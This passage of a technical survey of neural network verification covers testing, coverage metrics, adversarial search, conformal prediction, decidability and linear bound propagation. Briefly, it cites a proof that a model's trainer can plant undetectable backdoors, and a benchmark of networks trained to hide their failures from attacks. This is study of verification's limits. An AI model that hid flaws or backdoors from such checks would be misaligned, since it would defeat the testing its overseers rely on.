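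The testing tool DeepXplore takes several networks trained for the same task and adjusts an input step by step until the networks disagree and previously inactive units become active. It found thousands of errors in 15 networks, about one per second on a laptop. In one case, a steering network correctly turned left at a bend but turned right, into the guardrail, when the image was slightly darker.

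Treating disagreement between networks as the sign of an error saves people from labelling every input, but it misses errors that all the networks share. Such errors may be common. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program ran on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Networks trained on the same data have another reason to make the same mistakes.

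Tests can achieve high neuron coverage without examining the network's behaviour closely. Two tests of the spiked network, at x = 0 and x = 1, together bring all four hidden units above a threshold of 0.5, but both miss the spike. Finer measures do better here. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes k-multisection coverage, which divides the range of each unit's output on the training data into k sections and counts how many the tests reach. The two steep units jump from almost 0 to almost 1 at the edges of the window, so trying to reach the untouched sections in between would lead a tester to the spike. In a large trained network, most untouched sections probably would not lead to anything significant.

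Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested whether higher coverage helps to find errors. They added a reward for more varied unit activity to two standard methods of searching for errors and generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks, including two fully connected digit readers. Only 2 of 64 comparisons showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and the number of errors found, and 33 showed a negative one. Aiming for higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. An earlier short paper, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), suggested that the errors credited to high coverage were found mostly because of the accompanying search for errors.

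Newer coverage measures also have problems. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines Neural Coverage, a leading measure from 2023 based on how much the units' outputs vary and vary together. If one unit outputs 10 and −10 on two tests, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so coverage falls even though more tests have been run. The measure's inventors avoid this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest.

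They also object to judging coverage by the number of errors found. A suite made only of difficult edge cases may find many errors and still leave ordinary inputs untested. If they are right, the results of Harel-Canada and colleagues do not rule out neuron coverage as a measure of how varied a suite is. Those results still count against using it as the target when generating tests, which was the purpose of the original tool. None of these measures gives an upper limit on the failure rate, let alone a proof.

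### Searching for the worst input

A more direct approach is to look for inputs that make the output as bad as possible. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that the network gets it wrong, and the usual way to find one is projected gradient descent. The search starts at a random allowed input, calculates the slope of the output with respect to the input, and takes a step in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation. If the step leaves the allowed region, the search moves back to the nearest allowed input. It repeats these steps many times, then restarts from another random input.

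On the two-unit network with the false specification y > 0.1, a search from x = 0 moves left and soon finds the counterexample at x = −1. A search from x = 0.5 moves right and gets stuck at x = 1, where the output is 0.150 and no small step lowers it. Only starts to the left of the peak at x = 0.25 succeed, so a random start finds the violation 62.5% of the time, and ten restarts almost always find it.

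The spike is harder to find. At almost every input outside the window, its effect on the slope is too small for a computer to register, so the search has no slope to follow towards it. A search that starts between 0.25 and 0.30 moves right, towards the window, but with steps of 0.01 it jumps over the window about nine times out of ten. Steps shorter than 0.001 would land inside, but only 2.5% of random starts lie in that range of starting points.

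Even much stronger searches can miss violations in a trained network with many inputs. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs while resisting attack everywhere else nearby. They then attacked the networks with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. The attacks missed 206 of the planted counterexamples. In the four fully connected networks, which used ReLU units and had only ten inputs, they missed 31 of 40. In networks with one convolutional layer followed by fully connected layers, all with sigmoid units, they missed 10 of 10 with 75 inputs but only 1 of 10 with 25. The missed counterexamples that Zhou and colleagues measured were typically less than 0.001 away from inputs that the network classified correctly, so the failing regions may be tiny. These networks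 were trained to hide their counterexamples, and attacks may miss fewer in ordinary networks.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can deliberately give it a flaw that no efficient test of its inputs and outputs will find.

Gradient search is still the natural first step, because it takes little computation and any counterexample it finds disproves the specification. SuperSimple, an entrant in the 2026 verification competition, does little more than run a gradient search and then make a quick attempt at a proof. Another entrant, SobolBox, relies on sampling and optimisation throughout. It spreads its samples evenly over the input region, searches from those with the most extreme outputs, and declares the specification true if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation.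 Ladner and colleagues quote its developer's description of these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, turns a set of tests into a guarantee about the next input. It works for any network, however large, and needs no access to the weights.

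The simplest version starts with a trained network and some fresh examples with known correct answers, called the calibration set. The tester records the size of the network's error on each example. With 19 examples, let q be the largest error. For the next input, the tester reports the network's output plus or minus q, and this range contains the correct answer with probability at least 95%. This is because the new error and the 19 old ones come from the same source, so each is equally likely to be the largest, and the new one exceeds all the others at most one time in 20. In general, for n examples and an allowed error rate α, the tester sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 999 examples and α = 5%, that is the 950th smallest.

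Conformal prediction needs only correct answers for the calibration examples, so it can be used even for questions such as whether a picture shows a dog. A classifier that uses it reports a set of labels that contains the correct one with the chosen probability.

The same reasoning can also replace a proof about the network's output. If we run the spiked network on 999 random inputs and record the smallest output, the next output will be at least that large with probability 99.9% or more. About six times out of ten, none of the 999 inputs lands in the window, and the smallest output is about 0.072. The resulting guarantee is then "above about 0.072, with 99.9% probability", although the output inside the window falls to −0.756.

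That report does not break the guarantee, because the 99.9% is an average over all the calibration sets the tester might have drawn and all the inputs that might come next. The network can therefore fail every time in one small region if it does well enough elsewhere. Similarly, a medical classifier could reach its promised 95% for patients overall but fall far short for a rare group. Testers can calibrate separately for groups they know about in advance if they have enough examples of each.

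Two entrants in the 2026 competition, NNV and its successor n2v, include conformal methods alongside their proofs. NNV's developers say that these methods scale better to larger networks and inputs but give only probabilistic guarantees. The guarantees also require calibration inputs and later inputs to come from the same source, so an attacker who knows about the window can defeat them by sending the spiked network x = 0.3005 every time.

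## Can a computer always decide whether a property holds?

A verifier can be both sound and complete only if verification is decidable. A problem is decidable if some algorithm stops with the right answer on every instance. Its complexity describes how the running time grows with the size of the instance. Verification is decidable for ReLU networks, although probably slow in the worst case. Nobody knows whether it is decidable for sigmoid networks with more than one hidden layer.

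### ReLU networks

Each ReLU unit is either on (passing its weighted sum through) or off (giving 0). Once we fix the pattern of on and off units, the whole network is a linear function. If the specification is also linear, linear programming can quickly check whether any input in the region produces that pattern and violates the specification. A network with n hidden units has at most 2^n patterns, so an algorithm can check them all and is certain to finish, but with 300 units there are up to about 2 × 10^90 patterns.

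Bollig uses a different method to prove that a computer can always decide whether any statement in a language of linear statements about ReLU networks is true. The method represents real numbers as infinite strings of symbols, which simple abstract machines can read.

Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network violates a specification is NP-complete. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange later repaired flaws in the proof and showed that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. Here the certificate is the pattern of on and off units at a violating input, which a computer can check by solving one linear program. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, since a fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem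 in NP.

To show that verification is this hard, we can turn a logic puzzle into a network. Take two statements a and b and the formula "(a or b) and (not a or not b)", which is true if exactly one of them is true. Let the network have inputs a and b between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false, and let its output be

y = ReLU(1 − a − b) + ReLU(a + b − 1) + p(a) + p(b), with p(a) = ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1)

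The first unit outputs 0 if a + b is at least 1, which means that "a or b" is true when a and b are each 0 or 1. The second unit does the same for "not a or not b". The penalty p(a) is the distance from a to the nearer of 0 and 1, so it is zero only at those two values.

| a | b | unit for "a or b" | unit for "not a or not b" | penalties | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
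| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last row shows why the penalties are necessary. Without them, the network would accept "half true" as a solution.

The output is never negative, and it is 0 exactly when the inputs satisfy the formula, so the specification y > 0 holds if and only if the formula has no solution. The same construction works for any formula made of clauses joined by "and", where each clause joins up to three statements or their negations by "or". It needs one unit per clause and two per variable. Deciding whether such a formula has a solution is called 3-SAT, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

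Proving that a specification holds means showing that no violation exists, a problem in the class called coNP. Most complexity theorists believe that NP and coNP are different. If they are right, some true specifications of ReLU networks have no short proof in any format. Isac and colleagues note that for certain restricted kinds of ReLU network and specification, verification takes only polynomial time, which means it grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

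### Sigmoid networks with one hidden layer

A sigmoid network has no linear pieces to go through, so this algorithm does not apply. With one hidden layer, a change of variables helps. In the two-unit network y = σ(2x) − σ(2x−1), write t for e^(−x), which is always positive. Then

σ(2x) = 1/(1 + t²) and σ(2x−1) = 1/(1 + e·t²)

The specification y > 0 is violated only if 1/(1 + t²) ≤ 1/(1 + e·t²), which simplifies to (e − 1)t² ≤ 0. No positive t satisfies this, so the specification holds. The substitution turned a question about exponentials into one about polynomials, and Alfred Tarski published an algorithm in 1951 that decides every such question about real numbers.

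*Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) uses this substitution to prove that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer and an interval of allowed values for each input. The proof assumes that the weights into the hidden layer are rational, that e^b is rational for every bias b, and that e^(α/d) is rational for every endpoint α of an input interval, where d is the product of the weights' denominators.

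They call this assumption mild because a tiny change to the parameters can satisfy it. But the two-unit network does not satisfy it, since its bias of −1 gives e^(−1), which is irrational. Because e^q is irrational for every rational q except 0, no network with an ordinary non-zero decimal bias satisfies it either. Changing the bias from −1 to −ln 2.718, about −0.9999, would make that bias satisfy the assumption, but the proof would then apply to a slightly different network.

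The assumption is unnecessary when all the weights, biases and interval ends are rational, as numbers stored in a computer are. Every constant that the substitution introduces is then a power of c = e^(1/N), for some whole number N. Tarski's method reduces the question to whether certain polynomials in c with whole-number coefficients are positive, negative or zero. Charles Hermite proved in 1873 that e is not a root of any nonzero polynomial with whole-number coefficients, and the same follows for c. Each polynomial in c is therefore zero only if all its coefficients are zero, and otherwise calculating enough digits of c always reveals its sign.

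The satellite networks that estimate leaf area have one hidden layer, so an algorithm can in principle decide any such specification about them, but it would be impractically slow. The substitution turns every weight into a whole-number exponent, so a weight of 1.234 becomes an exponent of at least 617, and the running time of Tarski's method rises steeply with the exponents and the number of variables.

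The substitution fails when there is a second hidden layer. For example, σ(σ(2x)) becomes 1/(1 + e^(−1/(1 + t²))), which still contains an exponential. Ivanov and colleagues point out that one hidden layer is still enough for universal approximation, but this is little help to someone who has to verify an existing deeper network.

### Tarski's exponential function problem

Tarski also asked whether his algorithm could be extended to decide every statement that contains the exponential function, a question known as Tarski's exponential function problem. These statements may use addition, multiplication, comparison, exponentials, the logical words "and", "or" and "not", and the phrases "for every real number" and "there is a real number".

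Adding another function can destroy decidability. Sine is zero at regularly spaced points, so statements about sine can express statements about whole numbers, which no algorithm can decide in general. The real exponential function does not oscillate, and Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that every set of real numbers described by a statement using it is a finite union of intervals and single points (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026, *On the Elementary Theory of the Real Exponential Field*). For a sigmoid network of any depth with one input, the violating inputs therefore form finitely many intervals or isolated points. With more inputs, they form finitely many connected pieces, although Wilkie's theorem gives no minimum size for these pieces.

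Isac and colleagues prove that Tarski's problem is equivalent to verifying networks that may mix ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU activation functions. NLReLU, which is less common, computes ln(1 + x) for positive x and 0 otherwise.

An algorithm for Tarski's problem would verify such networks. We replace each condition y = σ(x) with (e^x + 1)·y = e^x, which is equivalent and can be written in Tarski's language. The other three functions can be translated similarly. The claim that some input violates the specification is then a statement in that language, so the algorithm can decide whether it is true.

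For the converse, suppose we have a complete verifier for mixed networks. It can handle only weighted sums and the four activation functions, and Tarski's statements also contain products and exponentials, so the task is to build these out of units. Isac and colleagues start with the logarithm. A query can run a unit backwards by asking for a number whose sigmoid is x, and the same works for tanh. For x between 0 and 1, this gives

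- σ^(−1)(x) = ln x − ln(1 − x)
- 2·tanh^(−1)(x) = ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x)
- NLReLU(x) = ln(1 + x)

Subtracting the second line from the first and adding the third gives exactly ln x. At x = 0.5, the three lines are 0, 1.0986 and 0.4055, so the result is −0.693, which is ln 0.5. For x of 1 or more, NLReLU(x − 1) gives ln x directly. Products then follow from ln(ab) = ln a + ln b, with separate cases for negative numbers and zero.

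The remaining obstacle is that Tarski's statements can alternate between "for every" and "there is", whereas a verification query is only about whether some numbers exist. Wilkie's work implies that each of Tarski's statements has an equivalent that uses only "there is", but Isac and colleagues knew of no general procedure for finding it. They therefore use the function e^(1/(1 + x²)) in place of the full exponential. Angus Macintyre and Wilkie had shown that such a procedure exists for statements with this function, and that an algorithm for deciding those statements would settle Tarski's original problem.

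The converse does not cover purely sigmoid networks, because the construction requires NLReLU, though not tanh, which is a rescaled sigmoid. If the answer to Tarski's problem is yes, a sound and complete verifier exists for sigmoid networks of any depth. If the answer is no, mixed networks have no such verifier, but sigmoid networks still might. Isac and colleagues hoped to remove the need for NLReLU in later work.

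Training is closer to Tarski's problem than verification is. *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* (2023) proves that training sigmoid networks is exactly as hard as deciding whether statements of the form "there are real numbers such that …" are true, when the statements may contain exponentials. This result doesn't need NLReLU, because the weights are unknown in training. The network therefore multiplies unknown numbers, which lets the sigmoid express the exponential: e^x = σ(x)/(1 − σ(x)). The proof relies on freedom in the design of the network, and the paper leaves open whether the result extends to fully connected networks that use all their weights and biases.

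### Schanuel's conjecture

A computer can calculate a network's output to as many digits as we like. If the output is 10^(−50), the computer will eventually reach a nonzero digit, but if the output is exactly 0, it will produce zeros forever, and no finite number of them rules out a nonzero digit later. Hermite's theorem removed this difficulty for one hidden layer. Deeper networks contain exponentials of exponentials, and ruling out unexpected coincidences among them requires a more general theorem.

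Stephen Schanuel conjectured such a theorem in the 1960s. Its real form concerns n real numbers x₁, …, xₙ for which a sum of rational multiples is zero only if every coefficient is zero. The conjecture is that among the 2n numbers x₁, …, xₙ, e^(x₁), …, e^(xₙ), there are at least n that no nonzero polynomial equation with rational coefficients connects. For n = 1 and x₁ = 1, this gives Hermite's theorem that e is transcendental. For n = 2, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = e, it implies that no such equation connects e and e^e.

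Macintyre and Wilkie proved in 1996 that if Schanuel's conjecture is true, the answer to Tarski's problem is yes. Roughly, the conjecture guarantees that if an expression is exactly zero, there is an algebraic reason for it. An algorithm can then search for a non-zero digit and for an algebraic reason at the same time, and one search will succeed. Ivanov and colleagues used this result to show that verification of sigmoid networks of any depth is decidable if the conjecture holds. Macintyre and Wilkie also showed that a positive answer to Tarski's problem is equivalent to a weaker form of Schanuel's conjecture. Combined with the result of Isac and colleagues, this means that a complete verifier for mixed networks exists if and only if this weaker number-theoretic conjecture is true.

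Berarducci and Gallinaro give a new proof that Schanuel's conjecture implies decidability, and it leads to a simple algorithm. Their axioms are the usual rules of an ordered field, the rule that the exponential function is its own derivative and equals 1 at 0, and the rule that every bounded, non-empty set describable in Tarski's language has a least upper bound. If the conjecture holds, these axioms prove or refute every statement in that language. A computer could therefore list all possible proofs from them until it reached a proof of the specification or of its negation.

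Someone could run this program today, but it would be far too slow to be useful. The program is sound whether or not Schanuel's conjecture holds, because its axioms are true of the real numbers and so any answer it gave would be correct. Only its completeness, meaning that it always gives an answer, depends on the conjecture.

Number theorists have long believed that Schanuel's conjecture is true and very hard to prove. Berarducci and Gallinaro still assumed it in the June 2026 version of their paper. *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (September 2026) still calls the decidability of the real numbers with exponentials a conjecture.

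### What a positive margin changes

These problems concern exact real numbers, but a deployed network receives numbers with a fixed number of bits. It therefore has finitely many possible inputs, and trying them all would decide any specification about its actual outputs. For the satellite network, with 11 inputs of 32 bits each, that would take 2^352 runs. Verification with finite arithmetic is also hard in theory. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that verifying networks with heavily rounded numbers is PSPACE-hard for specifications about individual bits, so it is at least as hard as every problem in NP and probably harder.

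Exact arithmetic is less of an obstacle than Tarski's problem suggests, because a simple method decides every case in which the worst output is not exactly at the limit. Suppose the specification is y > 0 and the worst output is m, so the margin is m. Divide the input region into equal cells of width w and calculate a lower bound on the output in each. Suppose these bounds are too low by at most L·w, where L is a constant that depends on the network and the method. When w is smaller than m/L, every bound is above 0 and the proof is complete. If the region has d inputs, each with a range of width D, the number of cells is at most about

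(L·D/m)^d

The earlier proof, which tested the two-unit network at 13 midpoints, is an example of this method. The network has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so its output can drop by at most w/2 between the middle of a cell and its edge, and L is 1/2. D is 2 and m is 0.0718, which gives 14 cells, one more than that proof used. The specification y > 0.07 has a margin of 0.0018 and requires about 563 cells.

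We do not need to know m in advance, because we can repeatedly halve the cells and run the network at the midpoint of each. If the worst output is above 0, the bounds eventually prove the specification. If some input gives an output below 0, a midpoint eventually lands close enough to that input to be a counterexample. This method fails only if the worst output is exactly 0.

The specification σ(2x) − σ(x) ≥ 0 for x from 0 to 1 is such a case. It holds because 2x is never less than x on this interval and σ is increasing, but the two terms are equal at x = 0, so the margin is zero. However small the cells become, the one that contains x = 0 always has a lower bound slightly below 0, and no cell contains a counterexample. A person can settle this example in one line, but an algorithm that settled every such case for mixed networks would also settle Tarski's problem.

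An engineer would rarely rely on a specification that holds with no margin, since a rounding error could break it. We can therefore allow the verifier a small tolerance ε. It must still never prove a false specification, but it may raise an alarm if some output is below ε, even if none is below 0. Once the bounds are accurate to within ε, every cell either passes or contains an output below ε, so the verifier always finishes. Ivanov and colleagues similarly note that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks of any depth if every condition may be relaxed by a small rational amount.

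Wenjie Ruan, Xiaowei Huang and Marta Kwiatkowska proved in 2018 that finding the highest or lowest output to within a tolerance is NP-complete for networks whose activation functions have a finite Lipschitz constant, which includes sigmoid and ReLU. The sigmoid problem with a tolerance is therefore in the same complexity class as the exact ReLU problem.

Isac and colleagues extend this to specifications with several linear conditions joined by "and", "or" and "not". They add units to the network so that a single output is at least 0 exactly when the conditions hold. For two conditions u ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0, the new output is −ReLU(−u) − ReLU(−v), which is 0 if both hold and negative otherwise. A strict condition u < 0 needs an extra input s > 0 and the output −u − s, which can reach 0 only if u is negative. The number of added units is at most proportional to the size of the specification. The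 tolerance then applies only to the last output, and Isac and colleagues note that a more natural definition would allow a small error in every unit.

### The cost of many inputs

This method scales as badly with the number of inputs, d, as a grid of tests does, because the number of cells grows exponentially with d. Halving the margin doubles the number of cells along each input, so with ten inputs it multiplies the total by 1,024.

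A cleverer method could avoid many of these cells, but probably not in every case, because verification stays hard even when the margin is large. For example, the lowest output of the network built from a logic formula is 0 if the formula has a solution and at least 1 if it has none. When there is no solution, rounding each entry of any input to the nearer of 0 and 1 moves the entries a total distance T, which equals the sum of the penalties. After rounding, some clause is false, so all its terms are 0. Before rounding, those terms added up to at most T, so the clause's unit gives at least 1 − T. Adding the penalties brings the output to at least 1.

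We can build a similar network from sigmoid units by replacing each ReLU unit with a staircase of sigmoids, as in the staircase construction behind the universal approximation theorem. The number of units needed to keep the total error below 1/3 grows only polynomially with the size of the formula. The lowest output is now at most 1/3 if the formula has a solution and at least 2/3 if it has none. Deciding whether y > 1/2 holds is therefore NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, even if the lowest output is guaranteed to be at least 1/6 away from 1/2. The difficulty comes from having many inputs, one for each variable in the formula, since a margin of 1/6 would make verification easy for a network with a single input.

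NP-hardness concerns the worst case. Trained networks do not usually encode logic puzzles, so a verifier may handle them far faster than the worst case.

### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-completeness does not give a running time, so theorists often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) to get one. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced it in 1999. It states that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. Trying every assignment takes 2^n steps. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, mentions a method from 1985 that takes about 1.618^n. For 100 variables, that reduces the number of steps from about 10^30 to about 8 × 10^20, but the growth is still exponential.

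ETH turned out to be false. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof, together with a version for the proof checker Lean, and Anthropic published its own proof soon afterwards. OpenAI's algorithm decides whether a formula with n variables and m clauses has a solution, and even counts the solutions. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives its running time as

(n + m)^O(1) · 2^(O(n·log log n/√(log n)))

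where O(…) hides constant factors. The exponent grows more slowly than n multiplied by any fixed constant, which contradicts ETH. The difference takes a long time to show. With natural logarithms, and ignoring the hidden constant, the factor multiplying n is about 0.7 for a million variables and still about 0.36 for 10^100 variables. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler versions of the proof. In November Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass followed with an elementary, self-contained proof of 18 pages, as Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

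Several lower bounds on the running time of verification depended on ETH. For example, Vincent Froese and colleagues concluded in 2025 that, if ETH was true, simple enumeration was close to the best possible method for several questions about ReLU networks. ETH can no longer be assumed, so that conclusion no longer follows. Their reductions still show that these questions are at least as hard as certain other problems, because the reductions do not assume a running time.

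For the same reason, verification is still NP-complete. Cook notes that the refutation leaves P versus NP open, since the new algorithm takes less than exponential time but more than polynomial time. A polynomial-time verifier for all ReLU networks exists if and only if P equals NP.

The new algorithm has no practical use for verification at present. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), calculated that even the faster of the algorithm's two versions tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, and no computer could store a formula that large.

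A practical version might not speed up verification either. To use it, we would have to translate the network, including the arithmetic on its weights, into a logic formula, which could have many more variables than the network has units. An algorithm slightly better than exponential in the number of variables could then be slower than trying every on–off pattern of the units.

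## How can one calculation cover infinitely many inputs?

To prove a statement about a whole region of inputs, a verifier replaces each number in the network's calculation with a description of all the values it could take, such as a range or a pair of bounding lines. The result is an enclosure of the output, which contains every output the region can produce but may be wider than necessary. If the whole enclosure meets the specification, the network meets it for every input in the region.

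### Interval arithmetic

The simplest description is a range. Suppose each input xᵢ of a unit lies within a distance rᵢ of some centre cᵢ. The weighted sum z = Σwᵢxᵢ + b then lies between

Σwᵢcᵢ + b − Σ|wᵢ|rᵢ and Σwᵢcᵢ + b + Σ|wᵢ|rᵢ.

The sigmoid is increasing, so if z lies between l and u, σ(z) lies between σ(l) and σ(u). These ranges are the inputs to the next layer, and the same steps repeat until the output. The whole calculation takes about twice as much arithmetic as running the network once.

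For the running example, y = σ(2x) − σ(2x−1) with x from −1 to 1, the ranges are as follows.

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | −2 | 2 |
| σ(2x) | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| 2x − 1 | −3 | 1 |
| σ(2x−1) | 0.047 | 0.731 |
| y | −0.612 | 0.833 |

The specification y > 0 is true, but this range does not prove it. The ranges of the two hidden units are exact, so the error must come from the subtraction. The lowest value, −0.612, is 0.119 minus 0.731. The first unit outputs 0.119 only at x = −1, and the second outputs 0.731 only at x = 1, so no single input produces both. Interval arithmetic must allow for every combination of values because a range does not record which input caused which value.

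### Enclosing the sigmoid between two lines

Linear relaxation keeps some of this information by enclosing each unit's curve between two straight lines. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which does this for sigmoid, tanh and several other functions. The lines depend on the range of z, from l to u.

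If the range is wholly negative, the sigmoid curves upwards, so the chord (the straight line joining the two ends of the curve) lies above it and any tangent lies below it. If the range is wholly positive, the sigmoid curves downwards, so the chord lies below it and any tangent lies above it.

If the range includes zero, the curve bends first one way and then the other. A good lower line starts from the right-hand end of the curve and just touches the curve at some point d on the negative side. At that point, the slope of the line has to equal the slope of the curve:

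(σ(u) − σ(d))/(u − d) = σ′(d)

No simple formula gives d, but a computer finds it quickly by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. The upper line is the mirror image, starting from the left-hand end and touching the curve on the positive side.

| Range of z | Lower line | Upper line |
|---|---|---|
| wholly negative | any tangent | chord |
| wholly positive | chord | any tangent |
| includes zero | tangent through the right-hand end | tangent through the left-hand end |

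The last row has one exception. If the range is lopsided, the touching point can fall outside it, in which case the chord is the right line to use. Under the test in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2020), the chord is a valid upper line if and only if its slope is no greater than the slope of the curve at u. When the chord is valid, no other valid upper line is better anywhere in the range, because every such line has to pass on or above both ends of the curve.

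### Proving the running example in one pass

To bound y from below, we need a lower line for the first unit and an upper line for the second, since the network subtracts the second unit's output. We write z for 2x, which runs from −2 to 2.

The first unit computes σ(z), and its range includes zero. The lower line from the right-hand end touches the curve at about z = −0.917, which gives

σ(z) ≥ 0.4726 + 0.2040z.

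The second unit computes σ(z − 1), and z − 1 runs from −3 to 1. The chord has slope (0.7311 − 0.0474)/4 = 0.1709, and the slope of the sigmoid at 1 is 0.1966. The chord therefore passes the test, and

σ(z − 1) ≤ 0.3893 + 0.1709z.

We have rounded both lines away from their curves, so the inequalities remain true. Subtracting the second from the first gives

y ≥ 0.0833 + 0.0331z.

The right-hand side is lowest at z = −2, where it is 0.0171. So y is at least 0.017 for every x from −1 to 1, which proves the specification y > 0. The true minimum of y is 0.072.

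Lines work here because both units rise with x, so their slopes, 0.2040 and 0.1709, mostly cancel. Interval arithmetic doesn't track slopes, so it can't use this cancellation. The opposite pair of lines gives an upper limit of 0.331, while the true maximum is 0.245.

### Carrying the lines back through several layers

In a deeper network, the lines for the last hidden layer bound the output in terms of that layer's weighted sums. These are sums of the previous layer's outputs, which have lines of their own. CROWN therefore works backwards from the output:

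1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. To get a lower bound, replace each unit that has a positive coefficient with its lower line and each unit that has a negative coefficient with its upper line.
3. Multiply out the weights and collect terms, which gives a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs.
4. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain, then set each input to whichever end of its range gives the lowest value.

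Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, published an equivalent method called DeepPoly and illustrate it with a small ReLU network. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. Two hidden units compute a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and a unit in the next layer adds them. Both sums inside the ReLUs run from −2 to 2, so a and b each lie between 0 and 2, and interval arithmetic gives a + b ≤ 4. The chord gives upper lines for both units:

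a ≤ 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1 and b ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1

Adding these makes x₂ disappear and leaves a + b ≤ x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. The true maximum is 2.

The specification for this network is that its first output always exceeds its second. DeepPoly's ranges for the two outputs are 1 to 5.5 and 0 to 2, which overlap, so they cannot prove the specification. But the first output is p + q + 1 and the second is q, where p and q are the outputs of ReLU units. The first output therefore exceeds the second by p + 1, which is at least 1 because p cannot be negative. To capture this, verifiers bound the difference between two outputs directly by treating the subtraction as one more layer.

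A verifier could bound each unit more tightly with several lines on each side. For example, a ReLU unit whose range includes zero lies above both the line 0 and the line z. Singh and colleagues keep only one of these, because each additional line multiplies the number of combinations the backward pass must follow. They choose the one that leaves less area below the upper line.

CROWN needs the range of z for every hidden unit before it can draw any lines. It finds these ranges by running the same backward pass from each layer in turn, starting with the first. Zhang, Weng and colleagues give a running time proportional to m²n³ for m layers of n units each. In 2018 they could bound a network of more than 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core. For networks with three layers of 1,024 units that read handwritten digits, CROWN took about 1.8 seconds per image with sigmoid units and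 about 1.4 seconds with ReLU units to find the largest change to every pixel that it could prove harmless.

The method also works for the slope of a network. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* encloses both σ and σ′ between lines. The graph of σ′ is a hump whose curvature changes sign at about z = ±1.32, so the choice between chord and tangent depends on where the range lies relative to those points. Bounds on the slope over a region can serve as Lipschitz constants for that region.

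### Why the bounds loosen

Over an input range of width w, the chord stays within about 0.012w² of the sigmoid. Halving the width cuts this limit to a quarter but only halves the range that interval arithmetic gives for a single unit, so lines have the greatest advantage on small regions.

Lines can also fail to prove a true specification when the region is large. If we widen the running example's interval to x from −1.5 to 1.5, y > 0 still holds, with a minimum of 0.029, but the same rules for choosing lines give a lower bound of −0.096, which is too low to prove it. Interval arithmetic does much worse, proving y > 0 only on intervals narrower than 0.5.

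Depth makes this worse because errors in one layer increase the errors in the next. Loose lines in the first layer give the second layer ranges that are too wide, which forces its lines farther from their curves. Later weights then multiply the accumulated error. In the extreme case of an unlimited range, the only valid lines for a sigmoid are the horizontal ones at 0 and 1, which do not depend on the input.

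Measurements on trained networks are consistent with this account but do not rule out other explanations. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared how far every pixel of a digit image could change before each of three verifiers could no longer prove that the network's answer stayed the same. With Henriksen and Lomuscio's lines, the average distance was 0.0087 for a network labelled 3×100 (layers by units) and 0.0062 for one labelled 5×100, but the deeper network may simply have been less robust. A still larger network, labelled 6×500, reached 0.078, so differences between networks can easily outweigh the effect of depth.

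The shape of the input region also affects how tight the bounds are. Bound propagation is designed for boxes, in which each input varies independently. If the region is a ball, which limits the total size of the change, the standard method calculates its bounding lines for the box around the ball. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) calculates them for the ball itself and proves that this can tighten a layer's relaxation by a factor of up to √n for n inputs. For −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) on a disc of radius 1, the improvement is the full √2. This example uses ReLU units, but the mismatch between ball and box would also affect a sigmoid network.

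### Zonotopes and star sets

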